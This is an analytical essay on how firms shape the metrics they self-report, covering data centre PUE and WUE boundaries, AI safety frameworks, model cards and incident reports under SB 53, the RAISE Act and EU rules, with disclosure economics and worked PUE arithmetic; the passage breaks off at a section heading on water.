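# When regulated firms define the metrics they report: data centres, AI safety frameworks, model cards and incidents

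## What firms report about themselves and what they get to decide

Companies that run data centres publish figures for how much energy their buildings use beyond what the computers need. Companies that build advanced AI models publish their models' test scores and policies for what they would do if a model became dangerous. They also tell authorities, usually in private, when something has gone seriously wrong. Some of these reports are voluntary and the law requires others, but in nearly all of them the company decides part of how the measuring works. This is called metric discretion, meaning the part of a reported figure that the firm decides, such as its definition, its boundary or the threshold that matters.

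Google has disclosed how much its choice of boundaries can change a metric it reports. Its web page *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, whose tables run to the third quarter of 2024, gave the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of its data centres as 1.10. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.10 means ten units of overhead, mostly cooling and power conversion, for every hundred that reach the machines. A caption added that Google "could boast a PUE as low as 1.06 when using narrower boundaries". Reporting 1.06 would have reduced the reported overhead by 40% without a change to any building.

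The comparison is less simple than the caption suggests, because the two figures count different energy uses and cover different sets of sites. Lower down the page, Google attributes the 1.06 to its best site, under a looser reading of the industry standard, while 1.10 is the average for the whole fleet. The 1.06 figure is also old. In its 2012 blog post *Measuring to improve*, Google reported a fleet average of 1.14 and said it could have reported 1.06 at its most efficient location by counting only the data centre and the cooling equipment. Its full count also included the oil and gas that heat the offices, the losses in transformers, cables and backup power units, and the energy that generators draw. By 2024 Google could have reported 1.06 just by choosing one site, because its second facility at The Dalles, Oregon, averaged 1.06 over the twelve months to mid-2024 with everything counted.

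The first 2026 table in Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the current fleet figure as 1.09 over twelve months and 1.08 for the latest quarter. The page's introduction no longer mentions 1.06.

Google published the worse number, so this is not a case of gaming, which means using metric discretion to improve the reported figure without a matching improvement in what the figure stands for. It does show how much room there was. (Google also had a commercial reason to suggest that other firms' figures were flattering, and its remark that the looser reading is common in the industry is only its own account.)

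### Four kinds of report

PUE and its companion WUE, water usage effectiveness, are the usual efficiency figures for data centres. Both divide something the whole site uses by the energy that goes to its IT equipment, meaning servers, storage and network gear:

PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy

WUE = water ÷ IT energy

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets the detailed reporting rules under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, uses the same two formulas. An imaginary site uses 110 million kilowatt-hours in a year, 100 million of them for IT equipment, and takes in 50 million litres of water. Its PUE is 1.10 and its WUE is 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The ideal PUE is 1.0, and a site that used no water would have a WUE of zero. Neither ratio measures how much useful work the servers do, and a site can improve both while its total energy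 and water use grows.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. Many are built around capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon needs tighter security and stricter filters before release, then test each new model against that threshold. Twenty AI companies signed up to safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has since required the largest developers in California to publish a framework.

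A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, test results, risks and safeguards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short document setting out what a model was for and how well it performed, including how performance differed between groups of people. Developers of large models now often publish a much longer version and call it a system card. Much of it consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. The developer usually runs these tests itself (first-party evaluation), sometimes with an outside body doing some of the work (third-party evaluation).

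Incident reports, unlike the other kinds, record events. Frontier AI laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for developers and members of the public. A firm that finds no incident files nothing, so an empty record could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that somebody looked and decided the event didn't count.

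### Six decisions

A firm that reports on itself may control any of six decisions.

- What to measure. On-site water use often lowers a data centre's PUE, so an operator that reports PUE alone can show the energy saving and leave out the water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that thirteen of the twenty largest operators report both. Even then, some WUE figures count the water a firm withdraws and others the water it consumes, and for some the basis is unknown.
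- Where to draw the boundary. If a data centre shares a building with offices, somebody has to decide how much of the building's water belongs to it. The European Commission lets the operator use an estimate.
- Which sample or period to use. Google reports a PUE of 1.09 for its campus in Storey County, Nevada, in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.22 in the third. The twelve-month figure at the end of that year was 1.14.
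- Where to set the threshold. The California Legislature requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set those thresholds. Two firms could test equally capable models and only one of them find that its model had crossed a line.
- Who measures. As CSIS recounts, a duty to retain an outside evaluator entered the SB 53 bill in July 2025 and dropped out again before the final text. Developers now have to disclose only how far they involved one.
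- What to publish. A developer may black out parts of its safety documents to protect trade secrets or security. Under SB 53 it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Firms control more of these decisions in some areas than in others. The table covers only the main laws: the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. "US" in the table means the two state laws.

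| Decision | Data centre efficiency (Energy Efficiency Directive) | Safety frameworks (SB 53, RAISE, AI Act) | Model cards (SB 53, RAISE) | Incident reports (SB 53, RAISE, AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Rule: both formulas. Firm: a fallback water method if the preferred one is not possible | Rule: the kinds of severe risk. Firm: the tests | Rule: the topics. Firm: the benchmarks and tests | Rule: the kinds of event. Firm: whether an event fits |
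| Boundary | Rule: most metering points. Firm: the IT metering point at some sites without backup power units | Rule: the training compute that brings a model into scope | Firm: when a modified model needs a new report | Rule: leaves out deception that a test was designed to provoke (US). Firm: whether the AI system caused the harm (EU) |
| Sample or period | Rule: each site of 500 kW or more, previous calendar year | Rule: yearly review (US). Firm: when and how to test | Rule: publication no later than release. Firm: test conditions | Rule: deadlines for reporting |
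| Threshold | No pass mark | Firm | Firm, through its framework | Rule: mostly death, injury or very large damage. Firm: whether a deceptive model has "materially increased" the risk (US) |
| Who measures | Firm | Firm; a voluntary EU code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Firm, which must disclose any outside role | Firm; the public may also report (US) |
| What is published | Rule: authorities publish averages and keep single-site figures confidential | Rule: the framework and reasons for changes (US). Firm: redactions | Rule: summaries of risk assessments. Firm: detail and redactions | Rule: reports are exempt from public records requests (US) |

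The data centre column is the most tightly specified, probably in large part because energy use is metered and the European Commission could cite an existing technical standard for where the meter goes. AI developers have no equally settled way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

An entry marked "rule" can still depend on something only the firm knows. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, but the developer counts the operations and outsiders rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the threshold as of May 2026, according to CSIS. Incident reporting also depends on the provider's own judgement of cause. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately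 after it establishes a causal link to the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, with an outer limit of 15 days.

### Telling gaming from error, gaps and revision

Suppose an operator's reported PUE falls from 1.14 to 1.10 and nothing in its buildings has changed. The operator may have gamed the metric by narrowing the measurement boundary to look better. But a meter may also have failed, or the operator may be missing data from its least efficient site. It may also have had good reasons to replace a bad definition. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened from the reported figures alone.

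One check is to recalculate the new figure using the old definition. If the improvement disappears, it came from the change of definition rather than the cooling system. The change may still be justified, but the reason for it should hold even if the figure had got worse. It also helps a great deal if the firm announces the change before it knows the result and publishes both versions of the figure for a while. California law requires a large developer that materially changes its AI safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not have to show how its existing models would have fared under both versions.

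Honest errors should fall in both directions, and a firm acting in good faith should correct the flattering ones as readily as the embarrassing ones. A single odd figure is weak evidence of good or bad faith. Google lists a PUE of 1.24 for its campus in Lenoir, North Carolina, in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 1.11 the quarter before and 1.12 in the third quarter of 2025. The tables don't show whether the site ran inefficiently that summer or a meter was faulty, but the higher figure made Google look worse, so gaming is an unlikely explanation. A consistent lean towards flattering errors across many firms and years would be much stronger evidence of gaming.

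Missing data needs a different check, because operators may leave out figures they cannot collect or figures they would rather not report. In the first EU reporting period, operators that could not collect certain figures for technical reasons could omit them and explain why. These figures included total energy, IT energy and water, which are used to calculate PUE and WUE. To test whether operators used the exemption to hide poor results, researchers would need to know which sites already had the meters and whether the omissions were concentrated among sites that later turned out to be inefficient.

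None of this establishes intent. The best evidence of intent is internal information about which versions of the figure the firm calculated and why it chose the one it published. Intent also matters legally, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A firm can therefore publish a figure that misleads readers without breaking either law.

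### Voluntary reports and duties that the firm fills in

Google has published its PUE voluntarily since 2008, and its own policy keeps the boundary wide for the worldwide average. For operators reporting to the EU database, the regulation sets both the duty to report and most of the calculation. Frontier safety frameworks fall in between, because a large developer in California has to publish one but writes most of the content itself. This is a little odd, given that the California Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the findings that open SB 53. Publication is mandatory, but the thresholds are standardized only if developers happen to choose the same ones.

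The EU has reached a similar position in a different way. According to CSIS, the AI Act's duties for developers of the most powerful models are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The code calls for outside evaluation unless a signatory's model resembles one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The New York State Legislature set the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A promise that used to be voluntary therefore becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer the vague one.

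## Theory: when a firm that picks its own metric will mislead

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will reveal the truth about themselves even when no law requires it, but it mostly doesn't hold for data centres and AI developers. If it did, firms' freedom to choose their metrics would matter much less, because readers would see through any flattering choice. The ways the argument fails are a fairly good guide to where a firm that picks its own metric can mislead.

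### Why silence should give a weak firm away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could truthfully have said "at least three". In the same way, "at least six" has to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result for a wider class of persuasion games, and gives a firm facing its regulator as one example.

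Suppose the quality of many firms is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm knows its own figure and can either publish it or say nothing. If they all say nothing, readers expect 50 from each of them, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. Once those firms publish, the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, which gives every firm above 25 a reason to publish too. The average of the silent group falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after seven rounds only firms below 0.8 are still silent. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't require firms to be honest, only that readers are sceptical and firms want to look good.

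Smith's Stanford course slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a short proof that the process can't stop halfway. At any stopping point, the best silent firm could be no better than the average one, which is impossible unless the silent firms are all the same.

Grossman explicitly assumes that sellers cannot lie, that checking a claim costs nothing, and that buyers know the seller knows the truth. His example of a claim that fails is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because "best" has no fixed meaning. Letting a firm choose its metric creates much the same problem. Readers can check a PUE of 1.06 only if they know which boundary the operator used. A sufficiently sceptical reader could allow for this by assuming that any unstated boundary is the most flattering one available, but would need to know what the options were.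 A specialist regulator might know them, but most customers won't.

Unravelling also stops early if publishing itself harms the firm. In Smith's version of the model, a firm publishes only if its quality exceeds what readers assume about silent firms by at least the size of that harm. If the harm is equivalent to 10 points, the threshold T satisfies T − 10 = T/2, so every firm below 20 stays silent. For an AI developer, the harm could come from exposing a trade secret or a security weakness in the full result. California lets developers redact their safety documents on the same grounds.

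### When some firms have nothing to disclose

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) raised a more damaging objection. It asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. One answer is that outsiders often can't tell whether the manager has the information at all, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with no news.

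Suppose that 20% of firms have no evidence about their own quality and no way to prove that they have none. Their quality is average, so 50. The other 80% know their figure, and those below some threshold T keep quiet. The firm exactly at T must be indifferent between publishing and silence, which means that T has to equal the average quality of everyone who is silent. Writing x for T/100:

x = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8x × x/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8x)

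The numerator adds up the quality of the silent firms. The 20% with no evidence have an average quality of 0.5, and the fraction 0.8x that is hiding evidence has an average of x/2. The denominator is the share of all firms that is silent. Multiplying out gives 4x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is x = (√5 − 1)/4, or about 0.309.

So firms below about 31 can stay silent, and readers will rate each of them at 31. About 45% of firms say nothing. Slightly over half of those are hiding a bad figure, and the rest have no evidence to report. Readers judge the silent group correctly on average but can't tell its members apart, so they rate the worst firm 31 points too high and a typical firm with no evidence 19 points too low.

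Even a small share of firms without evidence raises the threshold substantially. If p is that share, the same algebra gives T = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p). Firms below 9 can hide when p is 1%, those below 18 when it is 5%, and those below 41 when it is 50%.

The theory closely fits AI safety testing, where a developer that publishes no result for a biological weapons test may have a worrying result or may never have run the test, and outsiders usually can't tell which. A rule that makes every developer run the test, or every operator install the meter, lowers p, the chance that the firm has no result. Silence then becomes stronger evidence of a bad result, even if the rule doesn't require publication. Requiring firms to publish whatever they already know is riskier, because it gives a firm that expects a bad result a reason not to test or measure.

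Real managers are more forthcoming than these models imply. Smith points out that they often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 analysis by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often they do so. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. The models assume that managers care only about how the firm looks today, which leaves out both motives.

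### Publishing the best of several true results

Milgrom also considered a reader who can take in only k of a firm's N results. The firm then shows the k best. A reader who knows N isn't fooled, because they can infer that the missing results were no better than the worst one shown. Milgrom left aside the case where the reader can't verify N, which is normal for anyone reading an AI benchmark score.

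Suppose a firm runs k tests of the same thing and publishes the highest score. Each test is unbiased, the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and they are independent of one another. The average gain from choosing is

gain = σ × ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z. The integral is the average of the largest of k draws. *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a table of such averages, gives 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If a model's true score is 70 and each test has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five tests will average 72.3 and the best of ten 73.1. The firm has made no false statement, since the score it published is one it really got.

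*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent scores is too high on average for any distribution with some noise, not just a bell curve. The paper is relevant to developers who privately test several variants of a model before publishing one.

Independence between the tests matters a lot more. Tests of the same model often share questions, and a lucky set of questions raises all the scores together. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) splits each test's error into a part shared by all the tests and a part specific to that test. A firm that chooses among the tests can exploit only the specific parts, so if the errors of every pair of tests have correlation ρ, its gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the gains for five and ten tests fall to 0.82 and 1.09 standard deviations. At 0.9, they fall to 0.37 and 0.49.

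Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on a small language model. They ran it in eight set-ups, varying the prompt and the randomness of its answers, on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They repeatedly drew small samples of those questions and compared the winner's score with the best set-up's score on the full 4,000. The winner's score was on average 3.09 percentage points too high when all eight set-ups answered the same 64 questions, and 18.87 points too high when each set-up got its own eight questions. Much of that difference comes from sample size, because a score from eight questions has about 2.8 times the error of a score from 64.

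An honest organisation gets the same bias whenever it picks its best-looking option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this bias in ordinary business decisions and recommends a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. A reader could adjust a published score in a similar way, but only with some idea of how many tests the firm ran and how noisy they were. Retesting the chosen option on fresh data is simpler. Biau shows that this removes the bias, provided the firm doesn't keep reusing that data until it likes the result.

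Two of Biau's other results concern how outsiders can recognise selection. An analyst who picks the most extreme result in either direction will be too high half the time and too low half the time, so errors that are consistently in one direction require a preference for that direction. Agreement between firms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several firms that all published their best result could agree closely and all be wrong. In one example with 2,981 independent analyses and a true value of zero, the published best result averaged 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033, a third of that of a single analysis.

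All of this concerns noise, which shrinks as the tests get larger. But a firm can bias a metric through its definition. An operator that leaves transformer losses out of its PUE gets the same advantage every year, however accurate its meters are.

### Effort moves to what is measured

A metric can distort a firm's effort even if the firm has no say in choosing it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer can do better with weak incentives or a flat wage, as long as the worker is willing to put some effort into each task anyway.

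In a toy example, an operator splits ten units of engineering effort between saving energy and saving water, and the benefit from each is the square root of the effort it gets. An even split yields a total benefit of 2√5, or about 4.5. If the metric covers only energy and the operator puts all ten units there, the energy figure improves but the total benefit falls by 29%, to √10, or about 3.2.

The energy saving is real, so this isn't gaming in the sense used here. The problem comes from measuring one thing and not another, and a mandatory metric can make it worse by making the measured result matter more to the firm. The same problem can also arise when a firm chooses what to report. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) describes a manager who expects to have good figures to show for one division and moves too many resources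 there to make those figures look better.

The broader pattern is usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is a sound warning, but predicting how quickly a metric will degrade, or by how much, requires knowing the mechanism. Larger samples and fresh data will help if the problem is selection among noisy tests, but not if effort has moved away from an unmeasured task.

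### Tests for firms that can cheat

A regulator that expects manipulation can design the test to account for it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied a regulator who commits to a test and a firm that can secretly alter the test's inputs, at a cost that rises with how much it alters them. Their running example is car emissions, where manufacturers have programmed vehicles to run cleaner during tests than on the road.

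Perez-Richet and Skreta's main advice is to set the pass mark stricter than the standard the regulator cares about. Suppose the regulator wants to approve cars that emit at most 100 units, and faking each unit of reduction costs the manufacturer a twentieth of what approval is worth. With a pass mark of 100, the manufacturer of a car that emits 110 can fake the ten units it needs for half of what approval is worth. With a pass mark of 80, the manufacturer of any car above 100 would have to fake more than 20 units, which costs more than approval is worth. A car at 90 is clean enough but would now fail an honest test, so its manufacturer fakes ten units and passes. They call this productive falsification, because it gets the right cars approved.

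I​t is an uncomfortable recommendation, since honest manufacturers with borderline cars end up paying to cheat.

*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that rules which leave firms no reason to falsify are attractive because they spare firms the expense of falsification and put them on an equal footing.

The advice also weakens as cheating gets cheaper. At intermediate costs, even the strictest possible pass mark doesn't deter every manufacturer of a bad car from cheating, and the best test passes some bad cars at random so that their manufacturers gain less from cheating. If cheating costs nothing, the test is informative only if cheating can be detected. This case is probably more relevant to dangerous-capability tests on AI models, where a low score is the reassuring result and a developer can get one at little expense by prompting the model badly or giving it too few attempts.

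Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a different problem, which is that some firms are better at gaming a metric than others. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) describes the score as a mixture of a firm's real quality and its talent for gaming. If every firm inflated its score by a known amount, readers could subtract it. When they can't, the more a decision depends on the score, the more the score reflects gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore advise the decision-maker to commit in advance to giving the score less weight than would seem right after seeing it.

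Commitment also matters over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation, where a bad worker can pay to fake good results. The need to deter faking limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can commit to a testing plan keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad. The equivalent for a regulator would be to keep scrutinising firms just as closely after it has come to trust them.

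In all these models, someone other than the firm designs the test. Under SB 53, the developer writes the test, takes it and sets the threshold, so there is no outside designer to act on most of this advice.

### The case for letting firms choose

None of this establishes that regulators should set every metric. A firm usually knows its own risks better than a regulator does, and a metric set by a regulator can be wrong from the start or go out of date. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations could go out of date if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. Those models would fall outside the law without being any safer.

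*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out the best-known version of this case. A regulator can prescribe a technology, set a performance target, or require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them. Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and a performance target works when the regulator can measure the result. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer argue for requiring the planning. In food safety, one of their examples, processors identify where contamination could occur, decide how to control it and keep records that inspectors can examine.

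Frontier safety frameworks fit that description well. Developers differ, methods change quickly, and the catastrophes the frameworks aim to prevent haven't happened, so nobody can measure their rate. Data centre energy use fits much less well, because a meter can measure it. Planning rules also depend on inspectors who can tell a serious plan from paperwork, and on firms that want roughly what the public wants. A food processor has its own reason to keep food safe, because it loses customers if it poisons them, whereas an AI developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

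Delegating the choice of threshold to firms is better than fixing one for all of them when the firms' bias is smaller than the regulator's uncertainty. Suppose the right threshold varies between firms, with a standard deviation of s around the regulator's best guess, and that firms left to themselves set it too leniently by b. If harm grows with the square of the error, average harm is proportional to s² under a fixed threshold and to b² under delegation, so delegation is better when b is smaller than s. If s is 10 points, a bias of 6 gives a harm of 36 under delegation, compared with 100 under a fixed threshold. A bias of 15 raises the harm under delegation to 225, which makes the fixed threshold better.

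Squared error understates the drawbacks of delegation, though. It treats a threshold that is too strict as just as harmful as one that is too lenient, and for catastrophic risks the lenient error is surely worse. It also ignores the comparability that readers lose when each firm uses its own metric. In favour of delegation, a regulator can reduce b without taking over the metric, for example through penalties or outside checks, while s tends to grow as a fixed rule ages.

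### Which predictions data can check

The disclosure models are easiest to test when a voluntary report becomes compulsory. Firms that used to be silent should turn out worse than those that volunteered. In Dye's version, firms hide only figures below a threshold, which is always below the average. If many above-average firms had the figures and still kept quiet, the cost of disclosure would explain their silence better than bad news would.

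If a firm publishes the best of several test results, the winner's score should drop when somebody retests it on fresh questions. The drop should be larger for firms that ran more tests and smaller where the tests were long or closely correlated. A drop would show that the published score was too high, but not that anyone meant to mislead, since honestly choosing the best option produces the same drop.

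Results that cluster just on the right side of a threshold are a common but ambiguous warning sign. Biau shows that an analyst who tries one method after another and stops at the first result past a threshold will tend to report a figure very close to it. But in Perez-Richet and Skreta's optimal test, firms that meet the real standard also cluster at the pass mark. An investigator needs a separate measurement of the firms in the cluster to distinguish the two cases.

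Researchers can test for shifts in effort by comparing measured and unmeasured outcomes before and after a metric starts to matter, ideally alongside similar firms that the metric doesn't cover. The argument for delegation is much harder to test, because estimating b and s requires knowing the right threshold for each firm, and nobody knows that threshold for catastrophic AI risk.

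## Engineering calculations: how one data centre can yield several efficiency figures

A PUE depends on where the operator measures IT energy, which months it averages and which sites it includes. Arithmetic can show how large these effects are, but not how often operators exploit them.

### From a 2007 white paper to an international standard

The Green Grid, an association of IT professionals, proposed PUE in its first white paper in February 2007. It wanted operators to be able to estimate a site's efficiency quickly and compare it with that of other data centres.

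Complaints about those comparisons soon followed. In 2008 Ken Brill, executive director of the Uptime Institute, which rates data centres for reliability, told an online seminar that there was "a lot of competitive manipulation and gaming going on". Data Center Knowledge reported that Brill had seen companies talk about a PUE of 0.8, which is physically impossible, but it did not name them. Brill was well informed, but he was not neutral, because the Uptime Institute was promoting rival metrics of its own.

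According to Energy Star's *Data Center Metrics Task Force Recommendations V2*, operators did not always apply data centre efficiency metrics clearly or consistently, so industry groups and US government agencies met in January 2010. The Green Grid then split power usage effectiveness (PUE) into four categories. Trellis described category 0, the crudest, as a measurement of peak load.

A plausible PUE may still be unrepresentative. In *A Critical Analysis of Power Usage Effectiveness*, Yuventi and Mehdizadeh (2013) argued that operators were likely to report the lowest PUE they had observed instead of the average. They imagined identical data centres in Chicago and San Francisco. Cold winters give the Chicago site a lower minimum PUE, 1.68 against 1.78, but hot summers give it a higher yearly average, 1.86 against 1.82. Comparing the minimums would therefore make Chicago look more efficient,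 although it is less efficient over the year. The numbers are hypothetical, and they inferred the reporting habit without surveying operators. They recommended calculating PUE from a full year of energy data.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) made PUE a formal standard in 2016. ISO/IEC (2016) required twelve months of data and set three categories, which differ in where the operator measures IT energy:

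- Category 1: at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the backup system that keeps servers running through a power cut.
- Category 2: at the output of the units that distribute power to the racks.
- Category 3: at the input of the IT equipment itself.

Some energy is lost as heat in the cables and transformers between these points. A category 1 meter is upstream of those losses, so it counts them as IT energy, which lowers the PUE.

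*Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), the current ISO/IEC text, now requires operators who can't measure total or IT energy as specified to label the result as a derivative, such as "partial PUE". But ISO/IEC has loosened its advice on metering efficient sites. In 2016 it recommended category 3 for any PUE of 1.20 or less, and it now recommends category 2 or 3 for a PUE of 1.15 or less.

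ISO/IEC previously advised against using PUE to compare different data centres and now prohibit it, because weather, load and backup requirements vary between sites. Yet ISO (2026) promotes the new edition on its website as making comparison across organisations easier. Some governments also set PUE limits. Germany requires new data centres to achieve a PUE of 1.2 or lower from 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Is Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) In Data Centers?*.

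### One facility, several PUEs

Suppose a data centre's IT equipment draws a steady 10 megawatts (MW). Cooling takes 2 MW and the power system loses 0.6 MW, so the site draws 12.6 MW and has a PUE of 1.26. Each of the other rows in the table starts from this facility.

| Case | IT power (MW) | Total power (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, metered at the IT equipment | 10.0 | 12.60 | 1.26 |
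| IT meter moved upstream of 0.3 MW of distribution losses | 10.3 | 12.60 | 1.22 |
| Warmer air: 0.5 MW more for server fans, 0.3 MW less for cooling | 10.5 | 12.80 | 1.22 |
| Upstream meter and warmer air together | 10.8 | 12.80 | 1.19 |
| Idle servers switched off | 8.0 | 10.34 | 1.29 |
| Coldest month | 10.0 | 11.60 | 1.16 |
| Same building when 20% full | 2.0 | 3.56 | 1.78 |

Moving the meter has a proportionally larger effect on apparent overhead at efficient sites. At a site with 1 MW of overhead, counting 0.3 MW of it as IT energy lowers the PUE from 1.10 to 1.07 and removes about a third of the apparent overhead. This is a good reason to insist on better metering when the reported PUE is very low.

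The warmer-air case is odder, because the site ends up using more electricity. An operator can save on cooling by letting the server hall run warmer, but the fans inside the servers may then have to work harder, and ISO/IEC count fans inside the racks as IT equipment. The extra fan power goes into both halves of the ratio. Adding the same amount to both halves of a ratio above 1 always lowers it, so the PUE would have fallen to 1.25 even if the operator had saved nothing on cooling. (The 0.5 and 0.3 MW are assumptions. At many sites warmer air may well save more than the fans use.)

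Malcolm Howe of the engineering firm Cundall told DatacenterDynamics that cooling fans can take as much as 10% of the power delivered to IT equipment in a conventional air-cooled rack. Servers' power supplies can waste another 5%, which also counts as IT energy, according to a Semiconductor Engineering article that urged a switch to more efficient power supplies.

Howe also described operators who move the UPS into the racks, which shifts its losses from overhead to IT energy without changing the site's performance. The 2026 ISO/IEC standard doesn't clearly settle this case, because it lists UPS losses as overhead but counts some power equipment inside the racks as IT.

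The ISO/IEC rules are much clearer about cooling that an operator buys from outside. If the imaginary site bought chilled water from a district supplier and left it out of the calculation, its PUE would drop to 1.06. The rules require the operator to measure the heat that the water carries away and multiply it by a factor, the electricity the supplier uses per unit of cooling. For 10 MW of heat and a factor of 0.2, that adds 2 MW and restores the PUE to 1.26. An operator who doesn't know the supplier's factor must use 0.4, which raises the PUE to 1.46 and gives the operator a reason to ask the supplier for the actual figure.

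PUE can also get worse when an operator saves energy. Suppose the operator cuts the IT load by 2 MW by moving work from half-idle servers onto fewer machines and switching the rest off. If half of the overhead is fixed and half scales with the load, the site uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE rises to 1.29. Liquid cooling can have a similar effect because it removes the server fans. An operator judged on PUE alone therefore has a reason to leave idle servers running, although switching them off would lower its electricity bill.

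With the upstream meter and the warmer air together, the site's figure falls to 1.19. If the regulator accepted that metering point, the site would meet a limit of 1.2 while drawing 0.2 MW more than it did when the figure was 1.26.

### Seasons, design values and selected sites

If the site's cooling load ranges from 1 MW in the coldest month to 3 MW in the hottest, its monthly PUE ranges from 1.16 to 1.36 around the same yearly average of 1.26. ISO/IEC let operators report PUE for less than a year but require them to call it "interim PUE", and a brochure could easily omit the word "interim".

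New buildings have the opposite problem, because they look inefficient until they fill up. In Computer Weekly's *Datacentre PUE*, the consulting engineer Ian Bitterlin gave the example of a site with a design PUE of 1.3 that reports 2.5 because it is only 20% full. Both figures can be right only if the overhead doesn't fall at all as the load drops, which is an extreme case. With half of its overhead fixed, the imaginary facility would report 1.78.

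An operator in that position can reasonably quote the design value, because the measured one is a poor guide to how the building will run when full. But design values tend to be optimistic. Yuventi and Mehdizadeh note that engineers often base them on equipment's full-load ratings, while most equipment runs below full load, where it is less efficient.

Companies with several sites have more figures to choose from. Suppose the owner of the imaginary facility also runs a new 30 MW site with a PUE of 1.15 and an old 2 MW site with a PUE of 1.80. Dividing the company's total energy by its total IT energy gives 1.21. Leaving out the old site gives 1.18, and advertising only the best site gives 1.15. A simple average of the three PUEs gives 1.40, which makes the company look less efficient than it is because the smallest site gets as much weight as the largest.

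Some omissions barely change a data centre's PUE. In a typical breakdown that Yuventi and Mehdizadeh cite, leaving out the lighting lowers it only from 1.79 to 1.77.

Most evidence that operators do these things comes from people in the industry. Jason Liggins, chief technology officer of Ark Data Centres, told Computer Weekly that some companies were "cooking the books", for instance by presenting their best data room as if it were the whole site. He was talking about competitors and did not name any.

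The arithmetic also can't show why an operator chose a particular PUE category. An operator might report a category 1 PUE because it wanted a lower number, or only because the UPS already had a meter.

### Water on site and at the power station

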